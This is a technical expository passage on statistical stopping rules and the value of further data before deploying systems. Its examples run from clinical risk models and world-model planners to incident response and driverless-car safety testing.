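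The Mozilla data give a better test of the second. In a validation sample, the program was most confident about 71 failures, and 51 of them (72%) were real faults. That is just below the 75% at which withdrawing code becomes worthwhile. After Vatsa and Eiers recalibrated the program, its average cost on 169 other failures fell from $16.18 to $14.16. But the 95% interval for 51 out of 71 is about 61% to 82%, so the validation sample couldn't show whether the true rate was above or below 75%.

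The count of conversations without a new state has to restart whenever the mix of tasks changes, as it might for the hospital during an influenza season. A change to the system can also require a restart. When Qwen received the program's checklist and more time to reason, 24 of 114 conversations (21%) reached states missing from the training data, although the customers had the same kinds of problem.

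The count also depends on the chance order of the conversations. When Vatsa and Eiers shuffled the training conversations 200 times, the number since the last new state mostly ranged from 18 to 677, which correspond to upper limits of 17% and 0.4%. They applied the test only after collecting all their data, so nobody has yet shown how well it works as a live stopping rule.

### Putting new data where support is missing

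The first condition concerns situations missing from the data. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) also look for missing actions. They study world models, which predict what will happen after an action. Their models generate a video of the result of each possible action, and a planner tends to choose the actions with the best predicted results.

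Their method, CURE, calculates a certificate that compares the planner with always taking some fixed action b:

certificate = predicted gain over b − ε × D

Here ε is the model's typical error on the existing data, excluding error common to all actions. D measures how much the planner and the fixed action b differ in actions that are rare in the data. To calculate D, one divides how often each would take an action by how often that action appears in the data, then takes the root-mean-square difference between the two ratios over the data.

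Suppose doctors gave a higher dose of fluid to 0.5% of patients and the standard dose to the rest. A system that always gives the higher dose has a ratio of 200 for that dose, and D is about 14.2. If the model predicts a gain of 0.3 over the standard dose and ε is 0.05, the certificate is 0.3 − 0.71 = −0.41. If doctors had given the higher dose to 25% of patients, D would be 2.3 and the certificate would be about 0.18. The model's average error and predicted gain are the same in both cases, but the hospital has grounds to trust the system only in the second.

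Kim and colleagues trust a model when the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every fixed action. This standard is modest because a policy that adapts the dose to each patient could still do much better than the planner.

If no model passes and the problem is missing support, CURE calculates roughly how many records each action lacks. With n records and k actions, each action needs at least n/(kM) records, where M is the largest ratio the developer will accept. In the example with 20,000 patients and five doses, if M is 20, each dose needs 200 records, or 1% of the total. A dose with 25 records lacks 175, and collecting those would take another 140,000 patients at the rate doctors now prescribe it.

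In one experiment, a simulated robot arm pushed blocks across a table, and only 0.5% of the training clips showed an action other than the default. Kim and colleagues added 300 clips chosen in different ways and retrained the model. Regret was scaled so that 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average for a random action.

| Source of the 300 new clips | Regret |
|---|---|
| No new clips | 0.73 |
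| Actions with missing support | 0.29 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action that the model ranked best | 0.34 |
| Actions about which the model was most uncertain | 0.38 |
| The existing behaviour policy | 0.38 |

The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the original data. Adding clips from this policy helped, but much less than adding clips of the missing actions. Choosing clips by the model's own uncertainty was no better than collecting more with the behaviour policy, which is another sign that uncertainty estimates of this kind are a poor guide to the value of new data.

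Collecting the same amount of data for every action did almost as well as targeting, because nearly every action lacked data. Targeting had a clearer advantage when the budget had to cover tasks with different amounts of support. In that case, an even split needed 900 clips to reach a regret of 0.13, while CURE needed 600.

Kim and colleagues tested targeted collection in five domains, and it reduced regret at low support in four of them. In the fifth, a simulated arm reached for a point with no block in the way, and targeting didn't help. They included this task as a control because its outcomes change smoothly with the action and there was nothing in the model to fix. Missing support is therefore not always a reason to collect data. In two other domains, giving more weight to the few clips of rare actions reduced regret by 0.23 and 0.13 without any new clips.

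The certificate also identified low-regret decisions better than video quality did. The 22% of decisions that passed it had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When Kim and colleagues chose the 22% whose videos best matched the real ones, regret was higher for those decisions than for the others, 0.49 against 0.26. A hospital could make the same mistake by judging a treatment system on how accurately it predicts the results of the doctors' usual choices.

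CURE doesn't determine whether the missing data are worth collecting, because the developer sets the number of clips beforehand. In a hospital, each new record of a rare dose means giving a patient a treatment that doctors have mostly avoided.

### Gathering evidence during an incident

A system in use also has to decide, case by case, whether to act or find out more. Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026) examines this choice in *Gather or Act?*, using a simulated chemical plant where a group of sensor readings has stopped changing. Either a network link has failed or the module that digitises the readings has frozen. The link takes about 40 minutes to repair and the module about an hour to replace. After the wrong repair, the plant may drift towards an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the right cause 97% of the time.

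Real incident logs record only one action per situation, so Mohammadi Ruzbahani copied the simulated plant at 9,908 decision points and tried between 4 and 35 actions at each. After each action, a fixed set of rules ran the plant for up to three hours. The penalty was 100 points for a shutdown, 2 for either repair and 0.2 for tracing the link. One set of incidents had a natural mix of faults. A second set, the stress set, had more cases in which the choice of action mattered, and about half of its incidents had no backup channel for the readings.

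Scoring each action by simulating it with the cause that actually occurred makes information look almost worthless. Suppose the link has failed and a wrong repair always leads to a shutdown. Repairing the link loses 2 points, and tracing it first can only increase the loss. Under this scoring, gathering evidence was the best action in only 1.1% to 1.3% of decisions.

The operator doesn't know the cause. If the link is 60% likely to be at fault, repairing it immediately has an expected loss of 2 + 0.4 × 100 = 42 points. Tracing it first has an expected loss of about 2.2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5.2 points, including the chance that the trace is wrong. Tracing first has the lower expected loss unless one cause is more than about 97% likely. Mohammadi Ruzbahani therefore also simulated each action under the other cause and weighted the two results by their probabilities given the evidence.

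With these scores, gathering was best in 7.9% of test decisions in the natural set and 14.0% in the stress set. A rule that always acts would therefore choose correctly between gathering and acting 92% and 86% of the time, the highest accuracy of any rule. But in the stress set, a rule that acted first had an average regret of 6.35 points, compared with 1.95 for the best learned rule.

Accuracy is misleading because it counts a needless trace, which loses 0.2 points and causes a short delay, the same as a missed trace that leads to a shutdown. The best learned rule gathered data too often, but most of its unnecessary checks lost few points. However, it still gathered data in 47% of the 75 stress-set decisions where acting was at least ten points better.

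Mohammadi Ruzbahani also tried a simple stopping rule that traced the link unless the probability of one cause reached a threshold, which was 75% in the stress set. Even with exact probabilities, its regret on validation data was 2.98, compared with 1.75 for the learned rule. When the threshold decided only whether to gather information and the learned rule chose the action, regret fell to 1.88, not significantly different from 1.75. A threshold on uncertainty can therefore work well if someone sets it by its effect on costs, as Mohammadi Ruzbahani did, and the system then chooses the right action.

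A reversible option reduced the need for evidence. Among stress-set decisions where the two causes could be confused, gathering evidence was the best choice in 33.1% without a backup channel but only 12.5% with one. Switching to the backup has little downside and helps whichever cause is the real one. The hospital may likewise need less evidence to start using a system if it can withdraw the system quickly and patients can recover from its early mistakes.

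### Separating model error from noise in a policy

The idea of treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently when choosing actions is older than these studies. In 2018, Depeweg and colleagues applied their decomposition to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from the rewards or costs of its actions. They chose policies that minimise

E[C] + Σ √(β² × epistemic variance + γ² × aleatoric variance)

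where C is the total cost, the variances are those of the cost at each time step, and the sum runs over the steps. A larger β makes the policy avoid situations where the model may be wrong, while a larger γ makes it avoid situations where outcomes vary even if the model is right.

On a simulator of an industrial plant, a policy that ignored both epistemic risk and risk from noise did well in the learned model but badly in the simulator. Penalising only epistemic risk gave the best trade-offs between cost and model error. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best trade-offs also required a large penalty on noise, because turbulence strongly affected costs.

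Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to critical care in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*. They used intensive-care records to build a simplified model of sepsis with 752 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs. Their system chose a combination every four hours and estimated the epistemic (reducible) and aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty of each choice. Epistemic uncertainty was generally lower in states the system had visited more often.

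This proof of concept did not test whether doctors made better decisions when they saw the estimates. The number of visits to a state is also an incomplete measure of support, because doctors may have seen thousands of patients in that state and never tried some of the 25 treatments.

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) set out four requirements for such estimates in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with training and be higher in environments very different from the training environment. Sampling from the epistemic part to choose actions should also lead to faster learning and better performance in new environments than sampling from the aleatoric part. Of the four methods they tested, they judged that only evidential networks, which directly predict a distribution over possible models, met all four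 requirements. But an estimate can fall with more data and still be far too low, as with the ensembles described earlier.

### Refusing to deploy because of noise

Depeweg and colleagues used their criterion to choose between policies, but it could also lead a risk-averse hospital to reject a system it understands perfectly. Suppose current care causes an average harm of 10 units per patient, with a standard deviation of 2. A new system would reduce the average to 9 but raise the standard deviation to 5. The hospital knows these figures exactly, so the remaining uncertainty is entirely aleatoric.

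If the hospital adds half the standard deviation to the average harm, current care scores 11 and the new system 11.5, so the hospital should keep current care. Expected utility theory can lead to the same choice if large harms count disproportionately. For example, if the hospital minimises the average squared harm, current care scores 10² + 2² = 104 and the new system 9² + 5² = 106.

The hospital already knows everything it could learn from more records of the same kind, so they can't change this decision and the EVPI is zero. A rule that stops when epistemic uncertainty is small would correctly end data collection, but meeting that rule doesn't show that the system is ready. The hospital could still look for a new measurement that predicts which patients will do badly.

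This argument is weaker when a system treats many patients whose outcomes are independent. Over 10,000 patients, the average harm would be 9 with a standard deviation of 0.05 under the new system, and 10 with a standard deviation of 0.02 under current care. A hospital concerned about total harm would almost certainly see less of it with the new system. It would have reason to reject the system only if it cared about the risk to each patient separately or if many patients could be harmed at once, for example by a software fault. Depeweg and colleagues penalise risk at every time step, even when variations cancel out over the whole run, so their criterion can reject a policy whose total cost varies little.

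### How far simulation can be trusted

In a simulator, researchers know the truth and can compare a choice with every alternative, but they also decide what counts as noise. In the simulated chemical plant, Mohammadi Ruzbahani made 3% of traces wrong at random, which made the errors aleatoric because no operator could learn which traces to distrust. In a real plant, the same errors might come from a faulty tool, and they would then be reducible because an engineer could remove them by finding the tool.

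The simulator's design can also determine the measured value of information. The rules that ran the plant after each first action ignored reports from human operators, so asking an operator for a diagnosis was never the best choice in the ambiguous cases, even though the diagnosis was right 85% of the time. Some results held up when the assumptions changed. As the penalty for a shutdown varied from 25 to 400 points, gathering information remained the best choice in 14.8% to 15.9% of the ambiguous decisions in the natural set.

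In the telecom study, the results depended on which language model played the customer. Qwen alone solved 31 of 114 tasks when another copy of Qwen played the customer. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, played the customer in 64 of those tasks, Qwen solved 45 of them.

In the Mozilla study, Vatsa and Eiers compared simulated results with real ones. They knew the results of all the relevant test reruns for 169 failures, but had to simulate the missing reruns to score all 1,173 failures in the test period. The table gives the average cost per failure for three policies.

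| Policy | Real outcomes | Missing outcomes simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Planning program without recalibration | $16.18 | $7.85 |
| Planning program with recalibration | $14.16 | $8.70 |
| Rerun once, then ask a person | $13.23 | $11.97 |

The simulation reversed the order. It used the same kind of model for rerun outcomes as the planning programs, which gave them an advantage. This advantage may not fully explain the reversal, because the program without recalibration also came first in two simulators that didn't share its model. The 169 failures weren't a random sample, since Mozilla had rerun each at least twice. The difference between the recalibrated program and the simple rule was also not statistically significant. Still, a developer who saw only the simulated results would have been far too confident in the planning programs.

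A simulator is most useful for finding rules that fail even when all its assumptions hold. The hospital could also vary the assumed effect of a rare dose to see whether any plausible value would change its policy. If none would, the hospital doesn't need more data on that dose. If some would, simulating more patients won't show which value is right, because the effect is an input to the simulator.

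## Patient data: sample size and the value of further study

Clinical risk models estimate a patient's probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days, from measurements like age and blood pressure. Researchers have used real patient records to work out how many patients such a model needs. They can set a target for how precisely the model should estimate each person's risk, or calculate how much treatment decisions would improve with more data. These two methods can give very different answers for the same patients.

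### Net benefit and the risk threshold

The triage hospital's 5% threshold reflects its willingness to accept 19 needless escalations per critically ill patient caught. In general, someone who is undecided about treating a patient with risk z must think that one needless treatment does z/(1 − z) as much harm as one correct treatment does good. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin used this in 2006 to define net benefit:

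net benefit = (true positives − false positives × z/(1 − z)) / number of patients

At a 5% threshold, each false positive counts 1/19 as much as a true positive. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients become critically ill.

| Strategy | Critically ill patients escalated | Other patients escalated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalate everybody | 60 | 940 | 0.0105 |
| Use the model | 54 | 300 | 0.0382 |

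Compared with escalating everybody, the model misses six critically ill patients but spares 640 others a needless escalation, which counts as much as catching about 34 critically ill patients. If the hospital's threshold were 20%, each needless escalation would count a quarter as much as a catch, and escalating everybody would have a net benefit of −0.175.

Wrong decisions are most likely for patients whose risk is near the threshold, where they do the least harm. Escalating a patient with risk p adds a net (p − z)/(1 − z) true positives on average, where z is the threshold. At a 5% threshold, failing to escalate a patient with a 10% risk loses 0.053 net true positives, while failing to escalate one with a 5.5% risk loses 0.005.

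### From sample size to each patient's interval

A model fitted to a limited number of patients has slightly wrong coefficients and therefore gives slightly wrong risks. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, show how to predict the size of this error before collecting any data. Their method is for logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors to get the logit of the risk, ln[p/(1 − p)]. It has five steps:

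1. Choose the core predictors, which are the ones that the model will almost certainly include.
2. Describe how these predictors are distributed together in the target population, using existing, pilot or simulated data.
3. Assume a model that links the predictors to the risk. This can be a published model. If there isn't one, the researchers assume an overall risk, an AUC and the relative weight of each predictor.
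4. Calculate how much an average patient reveals about the model's coefficients.
5. Use this to calculate an uncertainty interval for each person's risk at any sample size.

The fourth step produces Fisher's unit information matrix:

I = average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ

Here x lists a patient's predictor values, with a 1 in front for the constant term, and p is the patient's risk under the assumed model. The factor p(1 − p) is small for patients whose outcome is nearly certain, because they reveal little about the coefficients. With n patients, the 95% interval for the logit of a person's risk is

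logit(p) ± 1.96 × √(xᵀI⁻¹x / n)

and the last step converts its two ends back into risks. Because n appears separately from I, researchers can calculate the matrix once and then compare many sample sizes. Four times as many patients make the interval on the logit scale half as wide.

One of the paper's examples is a planned study to update a model that predicts foot ulcers within two years in people with diabetes. The model uses three yes-or-no signs: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and an earlier ulcer or amputation. Older criteria from the same research group require at least 453 patients to estimate the overall risk precisely and keep overfitting low.

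For a patient with none of the signs, the assumed risk is 2.2% and xᵀI⁻¹x is about 59. With 453 patients, the standard error of the logit is √(59/453) = 0.36, and the interval runs from 1.1% to 4.3%. For a patient with all three signs, the risk is 49% and the interval runs from 28% to 70%.

### Acute kidney injury in intensive care

The second example uses the records of 20,413 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, 17% of whom developed acute kidney injury. Before fitting any model, Riley and colleagues calculated how precise one with nine predictors would be if fitted to the full dataset or to only the 511 patients that the older criteria require.

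They also calculated classification instability, the probability that sampling error puts a patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. For each patient, this is the share of the uncertainty distribution on the opposite side of the threshold from the assumed true risk. They used a threshold of 10%, above which doctors might monitor a patient's kidneys more closely.

| | 20,413 patients | 511 patients |
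|---|---|---|
| Mean width of the 95% interval | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Largest width | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Mean probability of misclassification | 0.022 | 0.13 |

With 511 patients, the uncertainty interval for someone with a true risk of 20% would typically run from about 10% to 40%. The older minimum sample size can therefore give a model that is right on average but unreliable for individuals. With the full dataset, the probability of misclassification is close to zero except for patients very near the threshold. For a patient exactly at the threshold, that probability approaches 50% whatever the sample size, so a hospital that tried to remove all misclassification would never stop collecting data.

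The 0.022 covers only epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't mean that the model correctly predicts outcomes for 98% of patients. Of the patients it correctly places just above 10% risk, about nine in ten will not develop kidney injury.

The calculation is also only as accurate as the model it assumes. Riley and colleagues had to weight all nine predictors equally, after putting the continuous ones on a common scale, because earlier kidney-injury models were so poorly reported. They expect instability to grow if developers consider many other predictors, and cite evidence that it is often larger for other machine-learning methods. If the triage model is a neural network, the hospital should treat the formula as a rough starting point and check stability by refitting the model on resampled data.

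### When more patients cannot narrow the prediction

In the third part of the series, *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) extend the method to models that predict a quantity instead of a probability. Their example model uses age, height and sex to predict how many litres of air a child can force out in one breath, a common test of lung function. For each child, they calculate a range for the average among children with the same age, height and sex (the confidence interval) and a range for that particular child (the prediction interval).

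| Children in the dataset | Mean width of the confidence interval | Mean width of the prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 237 (the older minimum) | 0.206 L | 1.642 L |
| 654 (an existing dataset) | 0.124 L | 1.634 L |
| 100 million | Close to 0 | 1.629 L |

The prediction interval hardly changes because its width is 3.92 × √(V + σ²), where V is the variance of the estimated average and σ² is the residual variance in lung function among children of the same age, height and sex. More data reduce V but leave σ² at 0.173, so the width cannot fall below about 1.63 litres. A width of 1 litre would require predictors that explain about 91% of the variation in lung function instead of the assumed 77%.

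If residual variation this large makes predictions too vague to use, Whittle and colleagues advise looking for better predictors or reconsidering whether the model is worth developing. But a model with wide prediction intervals can still be useful. The triage model in the table above can't tell which patients will deteriorate, but using it is much better than escalating everybody. A hospital deciding whether to abandon a model needs to know the model's net benefit as well as its residual variance.

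### What perfect information about a heart-attack model is worth

A precision target doesn't show whether a narrower interval would change anyone's treatment. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, instead calculated the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) in units of net benefit. They used data on 40,830 heart-attack patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs, and drew 1,000 of them at random to develop a model that predicts death within 30 days. They set the threshold for more aggressive treatment at a predicted risk of 2%, so one true positive was worth 49 false positives.

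To represent uncertainty about the correct model, they resampled the 1,000 patients with replacement, fitted a new model and treated it as correct. They then calculated how much net benefit doctors would gain by using that model instead of the proposed one. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

| Strategy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 0.0478 |
| Use the proposed model | 0.0484 |
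| Use the correct model | 0.0489 |

The EVPI is 0.0489 − 0.0484 = 0.0005, or half a true positive per 1,000 patients. This is small in absolute terms, but the proposed model gains only 0.0006 over treating everybody, so knowing the correct coefficients would nearly double its advantage. With all 40,830 patients, the EVPI was below 0.00001.

This figure covers only the loss from having too few patients to estimate the coefficients. It leaves out anything doctors could gain from a new predictor and any loss from using the model on a different population. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also advise caution with machine-learning models, which have many more parameters and may misrepresent the uncertainty.

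### Validating a finished model

The hospital may instead have a finished model and want to know whether it works for its own patients. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, fitted a heart-attack model to the 17,796 GUSTO-I patients from outside the United States and tested it on 500 of the US patients. The paper's version of EVPI works for any kind of model, including a neural network, because it uses only the model's predicted risks and the patients' outcomes.

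At a 2% threshold, the model had a net benefit of 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everybody. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055. When the researchers resampled the 500 patients 10,000 times, the model had the higher net benefit in 75.9% of the samples, and treating everybody did in the rest. In one sample, treating everybody was better by 0.0074. If that sample matched the truth, a perfectly informed decision maker would gain 0.0074 by switching from the model to treating everybody. The average gain over all the samples, counting zero whenever the model was better, was 0.0005.

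About 800,000 people have heart attacks in the United States each year. Over that many decisions, an EVPI of 0.0005 amounts to 400 missed true positives or 19,600 extra false positives a year. The two losses are equivalent because one missed true positive counts as much as 49 false positives. The 400 are patients who would die within 30 days and whom the decision rule fails to select for aggressive treatment, which would save only some of them.

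The figure also depends on the prior. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, repeated the exercise with 500 patients, of whom 43 died, the same death rate as before. This time they used a flat prior for the death rate and for the model's sensitivity and specificity. The EVPI rose to 0.00125, or 1,004 true positives a year. Only two of the 43 patients who died had a predicted risk below 2%, and the flat prior for sensitivity has the same effect as adding one more death that the model caught and one that it missed. This reduces the model's expected advantage over treating everybody from 0.0020 to about 0.0002, which makes the choice much less certain.

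### Choosing the size of a study

The EVSI shows how much of this loss a study of a given size would recover. For a validation study, Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Draw a possible true death rate, sensitivity and specificity from current beliefs.
2. Simulate a study of N patients under those values.
3. Combine the simulated results with current beliefs and choose the strategy that now looks best.
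4. Record the true net benefit of that strategy under the values from the first step.
5. Repeat many times, average the results and subtract the expected net benefit of the best choice without the study.

At a 2% threshold, a study of 1,000 patients had an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of 0.00101, equivalent to 806 true positives a year out of a possible 1,004. Increasing the sample beyond 4,000 patients added little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was zero, so no validation study, however large, would be worth its cost.

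Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024), in *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*, did the same for developing a model. They started with 1,000 heart-attack patients and a threshold of 1%, and scaled the results to the United States.

| Further patients | True positives gained per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39 |
| 16,000 | 82 |
| Perfect information | 89 |

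The standard criteria require 2,013 patients. If that total includes the 1,000 already in the dataset, the developers would collect data on about 1,000 more and gain less than half of the possible 89. Safari and colleagues conclude that adding patients beyond the standard minimum still brings substantial gains.

The hospital could then pick the sample size with the largest net gain, as in the earlier triage table. But net benefit is measured in true positives, so to subtract the cost of a study, the hospital has to decide how much money or staff time one more true positive is worth.

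### Precision and value on the same patients

The two methods can give very different sample sizes, as the foot-ulcer study shows. Riley and colleagues calculate that the study would need 9,126 patients to give every patient an interval no wider than 0.1, about 20 times the older minimum. But they suggest that 453 may be enough, because doctors would offer preventive treatment at a risk of about 6% and most patients' risks are clearly above or below that.

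The published model and distribution of signs are enough to calculate the expected loss of net benefit for each kind of patient. Each expected loss in the table is the chance of misclassification multiplied by the loss it would cause. The calculations use a development sample of 453 patients and a future population of 100,000 patients.

| Signs | Share of patients | True risk | 95% interval | Chance of misclassification | Expected loss in true positives |
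|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 2.2% | 1.1% to 4.3% | 0.2% | 4 |
| Missing pulse only | 18% | 4.3% | 2.0% to 9.1% | 19% | 62 |
| Loss of feeling only | 12% | 6.3% | 2.9% to 13.3% | 45% | 16 |
| All three | 2% | 49% | 28% to 70% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Other combinations | 13% | 12% to 32% | – | 0 to 4% | 24 |

Patients with all three signs have by far the widest interval, which is why the precision target requires 9,126 patients. But they contribute nothing to the loss, because even a risk of 28% would justify treatment. More than half of the loss comes from patients whose only sign is a missing pulse. Their interval is 0.07 wide, so it already meets the target, but it includes the threshold.

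A study of 1,224 patients would reduce the total loss from 106 true positives to about 41, and one of 9,126 would reduce it to about 11. The first 771 extra patients gain 65 true positives, while the next 7,902 gain only 30. Going beyond 453 patients may well be worthwhile for a service with 100,000 future patients. For one with 5,000, the first increase gains about three true positives and the second between one and two. Whether 453 patients are enough depends on how many people will use the model, which the precision calculation doesn't include.

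A value-of-information calculation can also require fewer patients than precision targets do. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. The usual precision targets required 1,056 patients, mostly to estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough. The AUC alone would have required 359. The value-of-information calculation required considerably fewer patients than the calibration target, because the choice between the model and its alternatives becomes clear before the slope can be estimated precisely.

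Precise risk estimates have an advantage when people disagree about the treatment threshold. They are useful at any threshold, including one that a patient chooses with a doctor, whereas an EVPI of zero at one threshold does not imply an EVPI of zero at others. For example, if preventive treatment for foot ulcers had serious side effects, doctors might offer it only to patients with a risk above 20%. A patient whose only sign is an earlier ulcer or amputation has a risk of 13%, and with 453 patients the chance of putting such people above 20% would be about 18%. Riley and colleagues suggest 1,224 patients in this case, which would reduce that chance to about 7%.

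### Fairness between groups

Riley and colleagues repeated the kidney-injury calculation with ethnicity as a predictor, using the 795 patients that the older criteria require in this case. On average, White patients had intervals 0.13 wide and a 0.10 probability of misclassification, compared with 0.35 and 0.19 for Asian patients. The overall averages of 0.17 and 0.11 hid most of this difference because 72% of the patients were White and only about 20 of the 795 would be Asian.

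Narrowing the Asian patients' intervals to 0.13 would take roughly seven times as much data, or about 5,800 patients with the same ethnic mix. The hospital could reach that width with fewer patients by recruiting a higher proportion of Asian patients. When ethnicity was left out of the model, the intervals were about equally wide in both groups. But if risk differs between the groups, a model without ethnicity can give narrow intervals around an inaccurate estimate for one of them.

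When a group's intervals are too wide, Whittle and colleagues suggest collecting more data on that group, restricting the model to people for whom it is precise enough, simplifying it, or reporting the uncertainty openly. If every individual must meet a strict target, a few very unusual people can determine the size of the whole study. In their simulated data, they had to exclude the most extreme 0.001% of people to get stable answers.

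A model can help patients on average and still harm a group of them, even when there is no uncertainty left. Suppose the triage model raises net benefit by 0.004 for 97.5% of patients and lowers it by 0.02 for the other 2.5%. The average gain is 0.0034. If the hospital knows these figures exactly and must choose one policy for everybody, it should use the model and the EVPI is zero. To protect the smaller group, the hospital has to decide separately whether to use the model for them.

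Even then, small groups are at a disadvantage. A study of a group with few future patients can cost more than it gains, as with the small clinic in the earlier triage example, so the hospital wouldn't run it. A precision target gives patients in this group the same protection as anyone else, but the hospital may have to study many more people to meet it. Choosing between the two approaches requires an ethical judgment that can't be made from either calculation.

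### Using a model at another hospital

All these calculations assume that the patients in the study resemble those the model will serve. When the two groups may differ, much can be left to learn even with a large sample, as the COVID-19 model shows. Its developers had data on 70,349 patients from eight regions of the United Kingdom. Sadatsafavi and colleagues treated London as a new region and estimated the model's likely performance there from how much its performance varied among the other eight.

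The AUC would very probably be between 0.75 and 0.78. But the 95% range for the difference between average observed and average predicted risk was −0.25 to 0.24, so the model could greatly overestimate or underestimate risk in London. More patients from the same eight regions would hardly narrow this range, because it comes from differences between regions. Data from London would narrow it, which fits Young's point that reducible uncertainty depends on the source.

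The estimate also assumes that London differs from the other regions no more than they differ from one another. A hospital with very different patients would have to use expert judgement to widen the range, and its EVPI could be much larger than an estimate from the published data.

### Adopting a model while studying it further

In standard decision theory, the hospital should use whichever strategy has the highest expected net benefit now and decide separately whether to collect more data, so a positive EVPI is not in itself a reason to wait. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, point out that this holds only for people who are neutral about risk. People who are averse to risk would also support more research, but they may want stronger evidence before replacing current practice, because introducing the wrong strategy can have irrecoverable costs.

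In the first heart-attack validation, the model's expected advantage over treating everybody was 0.0020, or 1,600 true positives a year in the United States. If doctors kept treating everybody during a one-year study, they would expect to lose those 1,600. Even perfect information would gain only 400 a year afterwards, so it would take four years to make up the loss. With the flat prior, a year's delay would lose only about 130 true positives and perfect information would gain 1,004 a year, so it could make up the loss in about seven weeks. Two missed deaths among 500 patients are too few to show which calculation is closer to the truth.

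These examples demonstrate the methods on existing data, not actual decisions by a hospital or regulator. The heart-attack studies use data from a 1993 trial, and the COVID-19 study treats the model as untested in London, although it had already been tested there. In 2025, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues wrote that health policy makers widely accept value-of-information methods, but that researchers had not yet agreed on rules for using them to choose the size of a prediction study. Riley and colleagues report that many studies of prediction models give no justification at all for their sample size, although the TRIPOD reporting guidelines recommend one.

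## Records of operation: how much failure-free use is enough

Developers use operational testing to measure failures too rare to show up in a study of a few thousand patients. They run the system under conditions meant to match its real use and count the failures. Often there are none, and the developers have to decide how long the system must run without failing before people can rely on it.

### The rule of three

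Suppose the triage model has the same small probability p of making a fatal error with each patient, independently of the others. The chance that n patients pass without a fatal error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three that Vatsa and Eiers applied to conversations without a new decision state. After 300 patients without a fatal error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This means that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making no fatal errors in 300 patients. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 patients without a fatal error. A department with 100,000 visits a year reaches that number in less than four months, and a clinic with 5,000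 visits a year reaches it in six years. One fatal error among n patients raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

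The distance is much longer if the fleet has some failures, or if it has to be clearly better than human drivers.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
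| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of success. The 275-million-mile test is shorter, but a good car will often fail it. A car with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers has only a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death, and a car with half the human rate has a 22% chance. Even a car with a tenth of the human rate fails about a quarter of the time.

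Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013. A fleet that matched human drivers at the start of a 12-year test might no longer match them at the end.

A common objection is that a hundred cars is an arbitrary number. In a 2025 exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the hundred-car calculation was about whether to allow mass use at all. Regulators can see from past accidents that most types of large airliner were safe, but when they certify a new type they must judge whether it will be an exception.

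### Testing again after a fix

When a system fails an operational test, its developers fix the fault and want to know how much more testing it needs. Littlewood and Wright studied this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), after one of them took part in discussions about a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. The target was 99% confidence that the software would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 demands (situations in which it has to shut down the reactor). Reaching it takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure.

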